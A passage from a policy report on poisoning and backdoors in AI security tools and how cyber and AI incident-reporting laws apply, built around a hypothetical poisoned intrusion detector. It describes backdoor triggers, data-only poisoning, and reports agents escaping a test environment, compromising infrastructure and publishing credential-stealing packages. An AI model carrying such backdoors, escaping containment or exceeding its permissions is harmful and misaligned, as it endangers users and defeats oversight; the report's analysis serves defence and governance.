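Triggers that consist of a topic or a situation are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that poisoned models leak their poison, but not the whole scanner. In a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter, only one of 512 random outputs had anything to do with it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use knowledge of what a backdoor did to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Data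 Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a search for triggers cannot find poison that has no trigger, like the false medical articles.

A regulator could reasonably ask companies to scan models they obtain from others, but a clean result would not prove a model safe. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does, for example by checking commands before they run and requiring a person to approve risky ones. These controls would help with an agent that tries to download a strange program, but they would help less with a malware scanner that only outputs a verdict, because a false "safe" caused by a backdoor looks the same as an ordinary mistake.

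### Planted text and changed models

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked influence operation. Hershkovitz reports that the network has placed manipulated content on the open web, including several language editions of Wikipedia, and that this content "may later be scraped" into training data. This is evidence that someone planted text, but not that the text changed a model.

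A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have just found it through a web search, which would not affect the model's parameters. To show poisoning, researchers would at least have to get the claim from the model with search turned off. Even then, the model might have learned the claim from someone else who repeated it. The strongest test would be to train the same model with and without the network's pages, which few people outside the developer could do.

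Hershkovitz also counts the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION as real-world cases of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues showed that these attacks were feasible but did not poison any public dataset themselves. They searched two image datasets for signs that anyone else had poisoned them and found none. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to August 2026, found no public record of an attack that went from a dormant backdoor to large-scale destruction.

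### Why there may be no incident to report

If someone carried out such an attack, the planted text might have no visible effect for many months. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sent out login credentials only when the computer's date was in 2026. Anyone who tested it with an earlier date would have seen normal behaviour. With the file-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the victim's own computer activates the backdoor, so the attacker does nothing at that moment that an investigator could trace.

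*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, warns that users can mistake the effects of poisoning for an attack on the running system. The mistake would be natural, since prompt injection is often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. If a backdoor made an agent run a strange command after reading an email, an investigator would suspect the email before the training data.

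The attacker would also be hard to identify. The poison might have come from an anonymous comment or a website that no longer exists, and Hershkovitz describes the forensic methods for attributing such attacks as immature and costly. Microsoft's technical paper *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that a poisoned model can often be made to leak complete poisoned examples, which might help. A developer could search its training data for the leaked text and find the page it came from, but only if it had kept the data and recorded its origin. The provenance controls in British and American security codes are meant to ensure this.

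Most of these attacks would involve no unauthorised access, because the attacker publishes text on a domain they own or in an open comment section. A working backdoor probably counts as damage under US law, but a prosecutor would have to prove that whoever wrote the text meant it to corrupt a model. Nobody could notice or date an incident until the trigger appeared, and possibly not even then. The dataset maintainers who added hashes did so on the researchers' recommendation rather than under a legal duty. Inspecting samples of training data, as China requires, would be unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents in a large training set.

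## Incident-reporting duties applied to a poisoned intrusion detector

A company does not have to report a poisoned model until somebody notices the fault. Depending on the law, it may then have to report it within hours, within days or not at all. India's cyber agency lists attacks on AI systems among the incidents that organisations must report, and EU rules for security companies probably cover them too. AI-specific laws mostly do not, because they require reports only after death, injury or other serious harm.

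### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, a company sells an intrusion-detection service to organisations in Europe, the United States and India, including a hospital, a power company and a telephone operator. Each customer sends records of its network traffic to the company, which trains one shared model on all the records.

In January 2026, an attacker opens an ordinary paid account and sends in false traffic records that look like the daily activity of a small business. The records contain a pattern that the attacker's tools produce when they communicate with a hacked network. In March, the company retrains the model, which learns that the pattern is normal and stops flagging it. The model does as well as before on the company's tests. In mid-November, an auditor finds the fault and traces it to the January records. Nobody can prove or rule out that the attacker entered a customer's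 network in the eight months after the retraining.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Report due in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, the EU's security law for important organisations | An incident that "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption", financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Probably, from the detection company |
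| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | "A breach of security leading to" the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other harms | 72 hours | Not on the evidence so far |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | A "substantial" cyber incident | 72 hours | No, because the final rule is not in force |
| India's 2022 CERT-In directions | Listed incidents, including attacks on systems "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | 6 hours | Yes |
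| India's 2024 telecom security rules | An event with "real or potential risk on telecom cyber security" | 6 hours | Yes, from the telephone operator |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No |
| California's SB 53 | Among other events, tampering with a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |

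### When the deadlines start

Each of these deadlines starts when an organisation learns of the event or reasonably believes it has happened, so nobody has to report in January or March, when the attacker does the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends. For a poisoned detector, the incident could be the false records, the retraining or the first missed attack, but in practice the deadlines run from the date of the audit.

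A company that never audits its model may therefore never have to report. Customers are unlikely to raise the alarm either, because they simply receive no warning. This is a serious weakness, since people often catch what automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users of a cloud service can tell when it stops working properly, but the hospital in the hypothetical cannot see an intrusion that its detector has missed.

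The delay also destroys evidence. The CERT-In directions require organisations to keep system logs for a rolling 180 days. If the auditor arrives on 15 November, an organisation that has kept only what the directions require has no logs from before 19 May. The detection company still has the January training records, but may have deleted the logs showing who used the account. Its customers may have deleted the logs that would show whether the attacker got in during the first two months after the retraining. The draft American rule would require organisations to keep records for two years, but only those related to an incident they have reported.

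### NIS2 and the GDPR

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations must report only significant incidents. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state implements it through national law, so details vary.

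The power company may not have a significant incident to report. A regulator could stress the words "capable of causing" and argue that the detector's inability to detect one attacker for eight months could lead to severe disruption of the power supply. The company could answer that the disruption would come from a later intrusion, and that nobody has shown one occurred. Both readings are reasonable, and a cautious company would probably make a voluntary report.

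The detection company is subject to more precise thresholds, which the European Commission set in October 2024 for several kinds of digital business, including companies that manage other organisations' security. For such a company, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the integrity of data connected with the service. An incident can meet this threshold without a break-in, an outage or proof that anyone acted maliciously.

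The better view is that the company has to report, because the model's parameters are data that the company's service depends on, and they changed in a way the attacker intended. The company might still argue that the attacker compromised no data, since the January records were false when they arrived and nobody tampered with them afterwards, but that argument applies only to the records. The company would have to submit the early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of what had happened.

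Where applicable, NIS2 also requires organisations to tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat how they can respond to it. In the hypothetical, this warning might achieve more than the report to the authorities, because the hospital could then search its remaining logs for the attacker's pattern, which it had no reason to do before.

The GDPR applies less easily. Traffic records often contain IP addresses, which can be personal data, but the attacker added records and, as far as anyone knows, read none. European data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so the possibility of an undetected intrusion is not enough.

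The answer could change if the hospital searches its logs and finds that the attacker copied patient files in June. The hospital would then have 72 hours from that discovery to notify its data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The GDPR would apply to the theft, and the hospital would mention the poisoning in its report only to explain why nobody had stopped the theft.

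### The unfinished American rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its reporting duties do not apply until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a final rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

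An American power company that learned of the poisoning in mid-November would therefore have no duty under CIRCIA. Other federal or state rules might apply, especially those for its sector.

It is less clear what the final rule would change. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) describes the trigger as a "substantial" incident. CISA's 2024 draft gives that word four meanings:

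- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an information system
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations
- a disruption of business or of the delivery of goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud or managed-service company

The last of these comes closest to the hypothetical, since the attacker corrupted a supplier to reach its customers. But it requires unauthorised access to the customer's system or information, and the audit found no proof of that. A customer could argue that its security system had lost integrity, but the loss would be hard to call substantial when the detector still recognised every other attacker. The statute also expressly excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a system, so CISA could not simply add near misses to the mandatory rule.

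The draft rule may change before it is final. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought that CISA's June meetings might show how it would settle the main disputes. In October, the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text of the final rule was still secret, and listed the scope of reportable incidents among the points companies might want to contest.

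CISA's forms could also make poisoning hard to recognise. According to Mascellino, the agency's new reporting form, released in November 2026, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE's ATT&CK framework, but MITRE catalogues attacks on AI separately, in ATLAS, which includes the VirusTotal case described earlier. The detection company would probably have to tick "hacking techniques" and explain the rest in its own words, and CISA might then fail to connect the report with similar ones.

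### India's list of reportable incidents

Directions issued in April 2022 by CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, require companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies to report any of twenty kinds of incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The last kind on the list is "attacks or malicious/suspicious activities" that affect systems, servers, software or applications related to AI and machine learning.

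This entry is the main counterexample to the claim that cyber law ignores attacks on AI. It covers suspicious activity even without unauthorised access, damage or disruption. When the auditor tells the detection company about the false records, the company has six hours to report to CERT-In, at least for its Indian business. The entry would also cover many cases of evasion and prompt injection, if someone noticed them.

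A list this broad can be hard to apply. Read literally, it would require Google to report every spammer who presses "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. CERT-In's published FAQs suggest that the six-hour deadline is meant for more serious incidents, such as data breaches and intrusions into public infrastructure. The detection company might argue that a flaw affecting one attacker's traffic is less serious than that. Still, anyone arguing that poisoning is not reportable in India would have to explain why the list should not be read literally.

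The telephone operator is also subject to the Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules of 2024, which define a security incident as an event with real or potential risk to telecom cyber security (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). Since a potential risk is enough, the operator should report the flaw even if the attacker never used it.

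Agarwal and Nene, one of whom works at India's telecommunications department, nevertheless find a significant gap in Indian law for AI failures that involve no attack and no breach of personal data. One example is a traffic-management model that gives certain users slower service. Another is model drift, in which a model gradually gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. The study classes attacks on AI-based intrusion and anomaly detectors separately, as cybersecurity incidents. Its findings are therefore evidence of a gap for accidents, but do little to support the claim that Indian law overlooks poisoning.

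The two groups are easy to confuse. An auditor who found only that the detector had begun to miss one traffic pattern might reasonably attribute this to drift, and the company would then have an ordinary quality problem with nothing to report under the cyber rules. The change legally becomes an attack when someone traces it to the January records, which is possible only if the company kept its training data and recorded where each part came from. The duty to report therefore depends on records that the reporting rules do not require the company to keep.

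### The AI Act's "serious incident"

The AI Act has two reporting duties. One is Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. A detector used only for cybersecurity probably does not count as high-risk. Even if it did, the poisoning in the hypothetical has caused none of the consequences on the Act's list, set out at the beginning of this report. Nobody has died or lost property, and the power company has kept running.

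If the attacker later caused a "serious and irreversible" disruption of the power supply, the provider of a high-risk detector would have two days to report it. The time limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. A power cut that engineers repaired the same evening might not qualify, since it would be reversible. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticised.

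The Act's other duty, in Article 55, applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It would matter here if the detection company had built its product on such a model and someone had poisoned the model itself. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, point out that this duty relies on a definition written for AI systems, before legislators added the rules on models. A model is one component of a system, which is the product or set-up that people use for a task. They also conclude that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, an attacker who ruined a valuable model without breaking any equipment would have caused no serious harm to property.

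The Commission has tried to fix the definition through guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents, giving cyberattacks and parameter theft as examples. A voluntary code of practice for model providers contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, though Bastians and Herbosch find the Commission's reading persuasive because it serves the purpose of the reporting duty. Poisoning could count as a cyberattack under these guidelines, but a provider that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that there was no breach if the attacker had only published text on the open web.

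Events in 2026 suggest that such uncertainty affects what companies report. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of this incident. It filed no formal report about one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no report, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch think the uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's decision, but nobody outside the company knows how it was made.

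### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed in 2025. Until then, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had required incident reports for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

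One of the four kinds of critical safety incident covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters it learns in training), and their modification or theft. This could include model poisoning, but the incident is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as Sidhu and colleagues quote the statute. A developer that found an attacker's backdoor in its frontier model would have no duty to report it under this provision if no one had been hurt.

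Of the other three kinds of incident, loss of control also requires death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk has a higher threshold, which LawAI puts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It does not require physical harm, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted the same definition.

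The hypothetical falls outside SB 53 because an intrusion detector is far smaller than a frontier model and nobody was hurt. It is also unclear whether anyone modified the weights without authorisation, since the company changed them itself in a planned retraining. This uncertainty would remain even if California removed the injury requirement. It arises because the attacker poisoned the training data instead of breaking in and editing the model.

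LawAI recommends that California make several events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm, including unauthorised changes to the weights of unreleased models. It also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid reporting by not looking. In an order, the governor has asked state officials to propose amendments. A duty to maintain detection procedures would address the main problem in the hypothetical better than a broader definition would, if it also applied to the makers of security products.

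### Borrowed reporting channels

Few countries have built a reporting system for AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied nineteen countries and the EU, excluding the United States and China. They looked for rules on reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI and checked whether each rule specified a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions they found that require or recommend some form of reporting, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. In these twenty jurisdictions, only EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

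Eight of the 27 provisions send AI incidents through existing channels for reporting other events, such as data breaches, cyber incidents or financial crime. This is practical because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But Schwab and colleagues find that these channels keep their original conditions for when a report is required. An AI failure that leads to no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may create no duty to report, however severe its effects.

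Data-protection reporting duties do not cover the hypothetical poisoned security product, because the attacker is not known to have taken personal data. Cyber-incident reporting duties fit much better, since they are meant for hostile acts against computer systems, such as poisoning. The older and more general cyber rules in Europe and India therefore apply more readily than the AI Act or SB 53, which focus mainly on physical harm and catastrophes.

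A government can also change what triggers a report while keeping the existing reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told financial companies to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. The AI entry on CERT-In's list has a similar effect. Adding one line to an existing list takes little work, and the government does not have to create a new agency or define "AI incident" in general.

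The hypothetical differs from the documented cases mainly on the third of the four questions. There was no unauthorised access, unless breaking the terms of an ordinary account counts. The model got worse in a way that American criminal law would probably treat as damage, for the reasons given in the section on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ten months after the attack began, the audit provided an event that someone could notice and date, but none of the reporting laws required the company to commission it.

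### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

The obvious remedy is to require organisations to report before harm occurs, but companies and regulators have reason to fear the volume of reports. In the American consultation, commenters warned that the draft definition would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting", according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). One expert interviewed by Poireault estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. If each filed one minor report a month, CISA would receive about 3.8 million a year, or more than 10,000 a day, and its analysts might take longer to find the serious ones.

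Industry has an interest in fewer reports, so its warnings deserve some skepticism. But companies also face the problem internally. Sidhu and colleagues describe how automatic monitors of AI systems already produce so many alerts that checking them is a considerable burden, and they expect balancing sensitivity against workload to get harder as systems grow.

Near-miss reporting is the usual compromise. Under NIS2, a near miss is an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not occur. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The case for such monitoring is strong in principle, because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster with much less harm.

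No jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' study has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice mentions them, but leaves the provider to judge whether an event has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. Korea's guidance for financial companies is more demanding, asking them to report at once if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system "has occurred or may occur". But the guidance is voluntary and has no penalty for failing to report.

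Near misses are particularly hard to define for security products. Every phishing email that a filter quarantines could have compromised something but did not, so a mandatory duty to report near misses based on the wording of NIS2 would require an enormous number of reports about products that were working properly. By contrast, the poisoned detector would be a near miss for the hospital if the attacker never got in, but an incident for the detection company, because its model had changed.

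A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. LawAI prefers reporting duties based on observable events to those based on judgements about risk, because developers can more easily tell whether an event has happened. For security products, such a duty could require a company to report evidence that someone deliberately changed the behaviour of a model in use by tampering with its training data, parameters or updates. Microsoft's 2013 case and the hypothetical would trigger the duty, but the spammers' attempts to skew Gmail's filter would do so only if they had succeeded. Few cases are documented, so reports would probably be rare, although the duty might reveal that such attacks are more common than the public record suggests.

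Companies would still have a reason not to look closely for backdoors, since they would have to report any they found. Some measures aim to make reporting less risky. Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting those who report from sanctions, as in aviation. CIRCIA will keep reports from being released under freedom-of-information law or used as evidence in enforcement actions, though Poireault cites a warning that this does not protect the underlying incident. India's planned national database of AI incidents is designed to carry no threat of penalty. These protections should make companies more willing to report what they find, but they do much less to encourage companies to pay for audits that might find something, so they would work better alongside a duty to test.

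Reports are also of limited use if the regulator does not share them. In the hypothetical, the attacker might have sent the same false records to several competing detection services, each of which would see only its own small anomaly. Schwab and colleagues found no rule that requires anyone to combine reports from different providers and look for a common cause. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may share reports with parts of government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI therefore wants the office to be able to send those developers confidential alerts. An early alert would let companies that train on shared data, as many antivirus makers do, check their records before the next retraining.

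## European rules that apply before harm: the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against data poisoning, model poisoning and manipulated inputs, even if no one has attacked the systems yet. The Act does not treat most AI security systems as high-risk, so this duty does not apply to them. Many are instead subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of software and connected devices. That law has special rules for antivirus and intrusion-detection products, but its security requirements do not mention poisoning.

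### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that scores loan applicants or monitors pressure in a drinking-water network. Article 15 requires the provider of such a system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

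The article's fifth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is more specific. It requires providers, "where appropriate", to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning)
- attempts to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
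- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

The Act uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than this report does. The term covers a backdoored model that a company downloads and builds on, but not obviously a corrupt update in federated learning. This probably matters little, because the same paragraph also imposes a general duty to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The list also omits prompt injection, but a planted instruction is an input designed to make the model err.

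The word "unauthorised" could cause difficulty, because a spammer who presses "not spam" has permission to use the button. The better reading is that "unauthorised" refers to altering the system's performance, which no provider permits spammers to do. Otherwise the duty would not cover the most typical form of data poisoning, which the paragraph later names.

Under Article 15, the answer to the fourth question is therefore clear for high-risk systems. The provider has a duty before any harm occurs, and that duty does not depend on a break-in, damage or an event with an identifiable date.

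### Why most AI security systems are outside it

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. The list does not include spam filtering, malware detection or network intrusion detection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, and only a further legal act can extend it. The Act's explicit exclusions for security tools therefore matter mainly where a tool resembles a listed use.

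Annex III includes "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Under recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components". A recital explains a law and does not bind courts by itself, but the European Commission reads the Act the same way. Its draft guidelines exclude honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and tools that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, also excludes a system that monitors an energy company's networks for intrusions and malware, which is almost exactly what the power company's detector does in the earlier hypothetical.

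The same page classes AI-controlled cameras, radar and drone defences around an infrastructure site as high-risk because they directly protect its physical integrity. These systems would therefore need protection against poisoning, but an AI system that guards the network would not, even if an intruder could cause the same power cut by getting past either one. The Commission's reason is that a safety component must directly protect against physical harm. Its draft guidelines also exclude components designed only to prevent damage "caused by third parties", which describes nearly every security product and, read literally, the cameras around the site as well.

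Some systems are hard to classify. The page of examples lists a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but lists a very similar system as not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies. Attack detectors that learn from a plant's own sensor readings are also hard to classify, because an unusual reading may mean either an intruder or a failing pump. A provider that describes such a product as cybersecurity software would have a good argument for avoiding Article 15, unless it also advertises the product as a way to prevent explosions. Even with such advertising, the Commission would count the system as high-risk only if a member state had formally designated its operator as a critical entity.

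The exclusion can reasonably be challenged, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a hospital detector that misses ransomware can endanger patients. But a court would probably follow the recital, because it specifically addresses cybersecurity components. The exclusion also has a practical advantage, since formally assessing each significant change could slow down products that have to keep up with new attacks.

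Under recital 54, biometric systems intended solely for cybersecurity and the protection of personal data are also not high-risk. The European Commission's *Biometrics* places most everyday uses outside the high-risk category too. Unlocking a phone with a face or logging in to a bank with a voice is not "remote" identification, because the user takes part knowingly. Poisoning such a system to accept a stranger's face would defeat an important security control, but Article 15 would have required nothing of its provider.

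Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. This exemption is narrower than it looks. A bank's monitor for suspicious card payments does not assess creditworthiness, so it would be off the list anyway. The exemption matters for tools such as those that look for forged payslips in loan applications. The European Commission says such a tool is exempt even if its output feeds into the credit decision, as long as its main purpose is detecting fraud. An attacker who poisoned the tool could cause honest applicants to be refused loans. Annex III has no fraud exemption for life and health insurance, so Article 15 applies to a fraud check built into a pricing system, but not to one that counts as a separate system.

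Regulated products offered another possible route to high-risk status. *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* (Digital Watch) describes an earlier Commission document that would have treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and made this much less likely. A product now counts only if it needs an outside assessment because of risks to health and safety, and not solely because of other risks. The amendment's examples of other risks are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, so its effect on cybersecurity rules is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

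So the AI Act names poisoning but leaves out most of the systems that guard against attack. The Commission released its guidelines as a draft for comment until 23 July 2026, so their borderline examples may change. But Annex III itself omits ordinary antivirus software and spam filters, and guidelines cannot change the annex.

### The duty on the most powerful models

A company may build its malware scanner on another company's language model. If that model is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) separately requires its provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

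Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not list attacks. Its explanatory recital mostly covers leaks, theft and unauthorised access. These risks are serious because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but someone who publishes 250 poisoned documents on the open web steals nothing and enters no system. A provider could argue that it only has to protect the finished model file. The Commission could reply that the file is not secure if an outsider can control what the model does.

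The EU's code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, supports the Commission's position. It covers security throughout the model's lifecycle and includes checking training data for signs of tampering. It lists this check among measures against insiders, such as a disloyal employee, but the check could also find poisoned data from the web. The code does not specify a method or a success rate, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a few hundred well-disguised documents would be hard to find.

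In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union described voluntary codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider may still use the code to support its case. The larger limitation is that many security products use small models, including open-weight models, far below the threshold. Article 55 would not apply to any of the models researchers trained from scratch in the backdoor experiments.

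### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include devices and software, whether or not they use AI. It classifies them by how much others depend on their security. Class I of its "important" products includes software that finds, removes or quarantines malware, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts from across an organisation. Firewalls and intrusion-detection systems belong to class II, which has stricter rules. A simple spam filter is in neither class but still has to meet the basic requirements.

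A product's class determines who checks it. A manufacturer of antivirus software may assess its own product if it fully applies a recognised European standard, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. A manufacturer of an intrusion detector normally needs outside assessment or certification even if it applies such a standard. This is stricter than what most systems face under the AI Act, because providers of Annex III high-risk systems outside biometrics usually assess themselves.

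Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a product depends on how the company delivers it. The Act clearly covers antivirus software that customers install, like Cylance's. It also covers a model that runs on the manufacturer's servers if the installed product needs the model to perform one of its functions. A pure online service is mostly outside the Act, and the NIS2 Directive may apply to the company instead. Gmail's filter is therefore probably not covered as a product in its own right.

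Four of the Act's duties could help against poisoning:

- The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and take them into account in design, development and maintenance. For a product that learns, a sensible assessment would include retraining.
- The product must protect the integrity of data, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised.
- The manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds in components from others, which would include a ready-made model.
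- The manufacturer must test the product's security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years.

The Cyber Resilience Act's integrity duty, like the one in NIS2, fits tampering with a model's parameters better than it fits false training records. The Act also requires a machine-readable list of the product's software components. A ready-made model could reasonably appear on that list, but training data is not a software component, so two antivirus products with identical lists could have been trained on very different files.

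### Whether poisoned training data is a vulnerability

Several duties under the Cyber Resilience Act depend on what counts as a "vulnerability", which the Act defines as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not require faulty code, and it does not exclude a flaw that a model has learned.

The developer keeps the training data, including the attacker's examples P, so poisoned data is not itself a flaw of the product. Customers receive a model with parameters θ(D ∪ P), in the notation used earlier. If those parameters contain a backdoor, the product has a weakness that an attacker can exploit by supplying the trigger, which fits the definition well. A model with a blind spot for one attacker's traffic fits it too. Availability poisoning is less clear, since a detector that has become bad at everything may leave a particular attacker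 nothing further to do. But a court could regard a worse detector as weaker protection that any intruder can exploit.

The training process may also be a vulnerability. If a manufacturer retrains its product on whatever strangers submit, the product is susceptible to poisoning before anyone attempts it. On this reading, the manufacturer would have to deal with the weakness without waiting for evidence of an attack. Recital 77 of the AI Act gives this reading some support. It refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", which manufacturers should consider when assessing risks under the Cyber Resilience Act. The passage shows what lawmakers understood by "vulnerability", but an antivirus company could object that it concerns only products that are also high-risk AI systems.

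Evasion raises a different difficulty because the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC warned in 2020 of a weakness in practically all neural networks. If that weakness counted, nobody could lawfully sell a malware detector that uses a neural network. The Act avoids this result by requiring manufacturers to apply the rule on the basis of their risk assessment, and by defining an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively in practical conditions. The Cylance bypass would meet that test because it worked on a large share of real malware, but a change that fools a detector only in a laboratory might not.

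### Reporting a vulnerability or severe incident

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also applies to products that were already on the market.

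Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. In the earlier hypothetical of the poisoned intrusion detector, nobody could prove that the attacker had entered a customer's network. If the detector is a product under the Act, the company could say that it had found a backdoor but no exploitation. A regulator might answer that the attacker exploited the open training process in January, though this stretches the definition.

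The company would probably have to report anyway, because the Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents. An incident is severe if it could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions. A detector that lets one attacker through meets this description, even if there is no proof of an intrusion. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, so the hospital in the hypothetical could start searching its logs.

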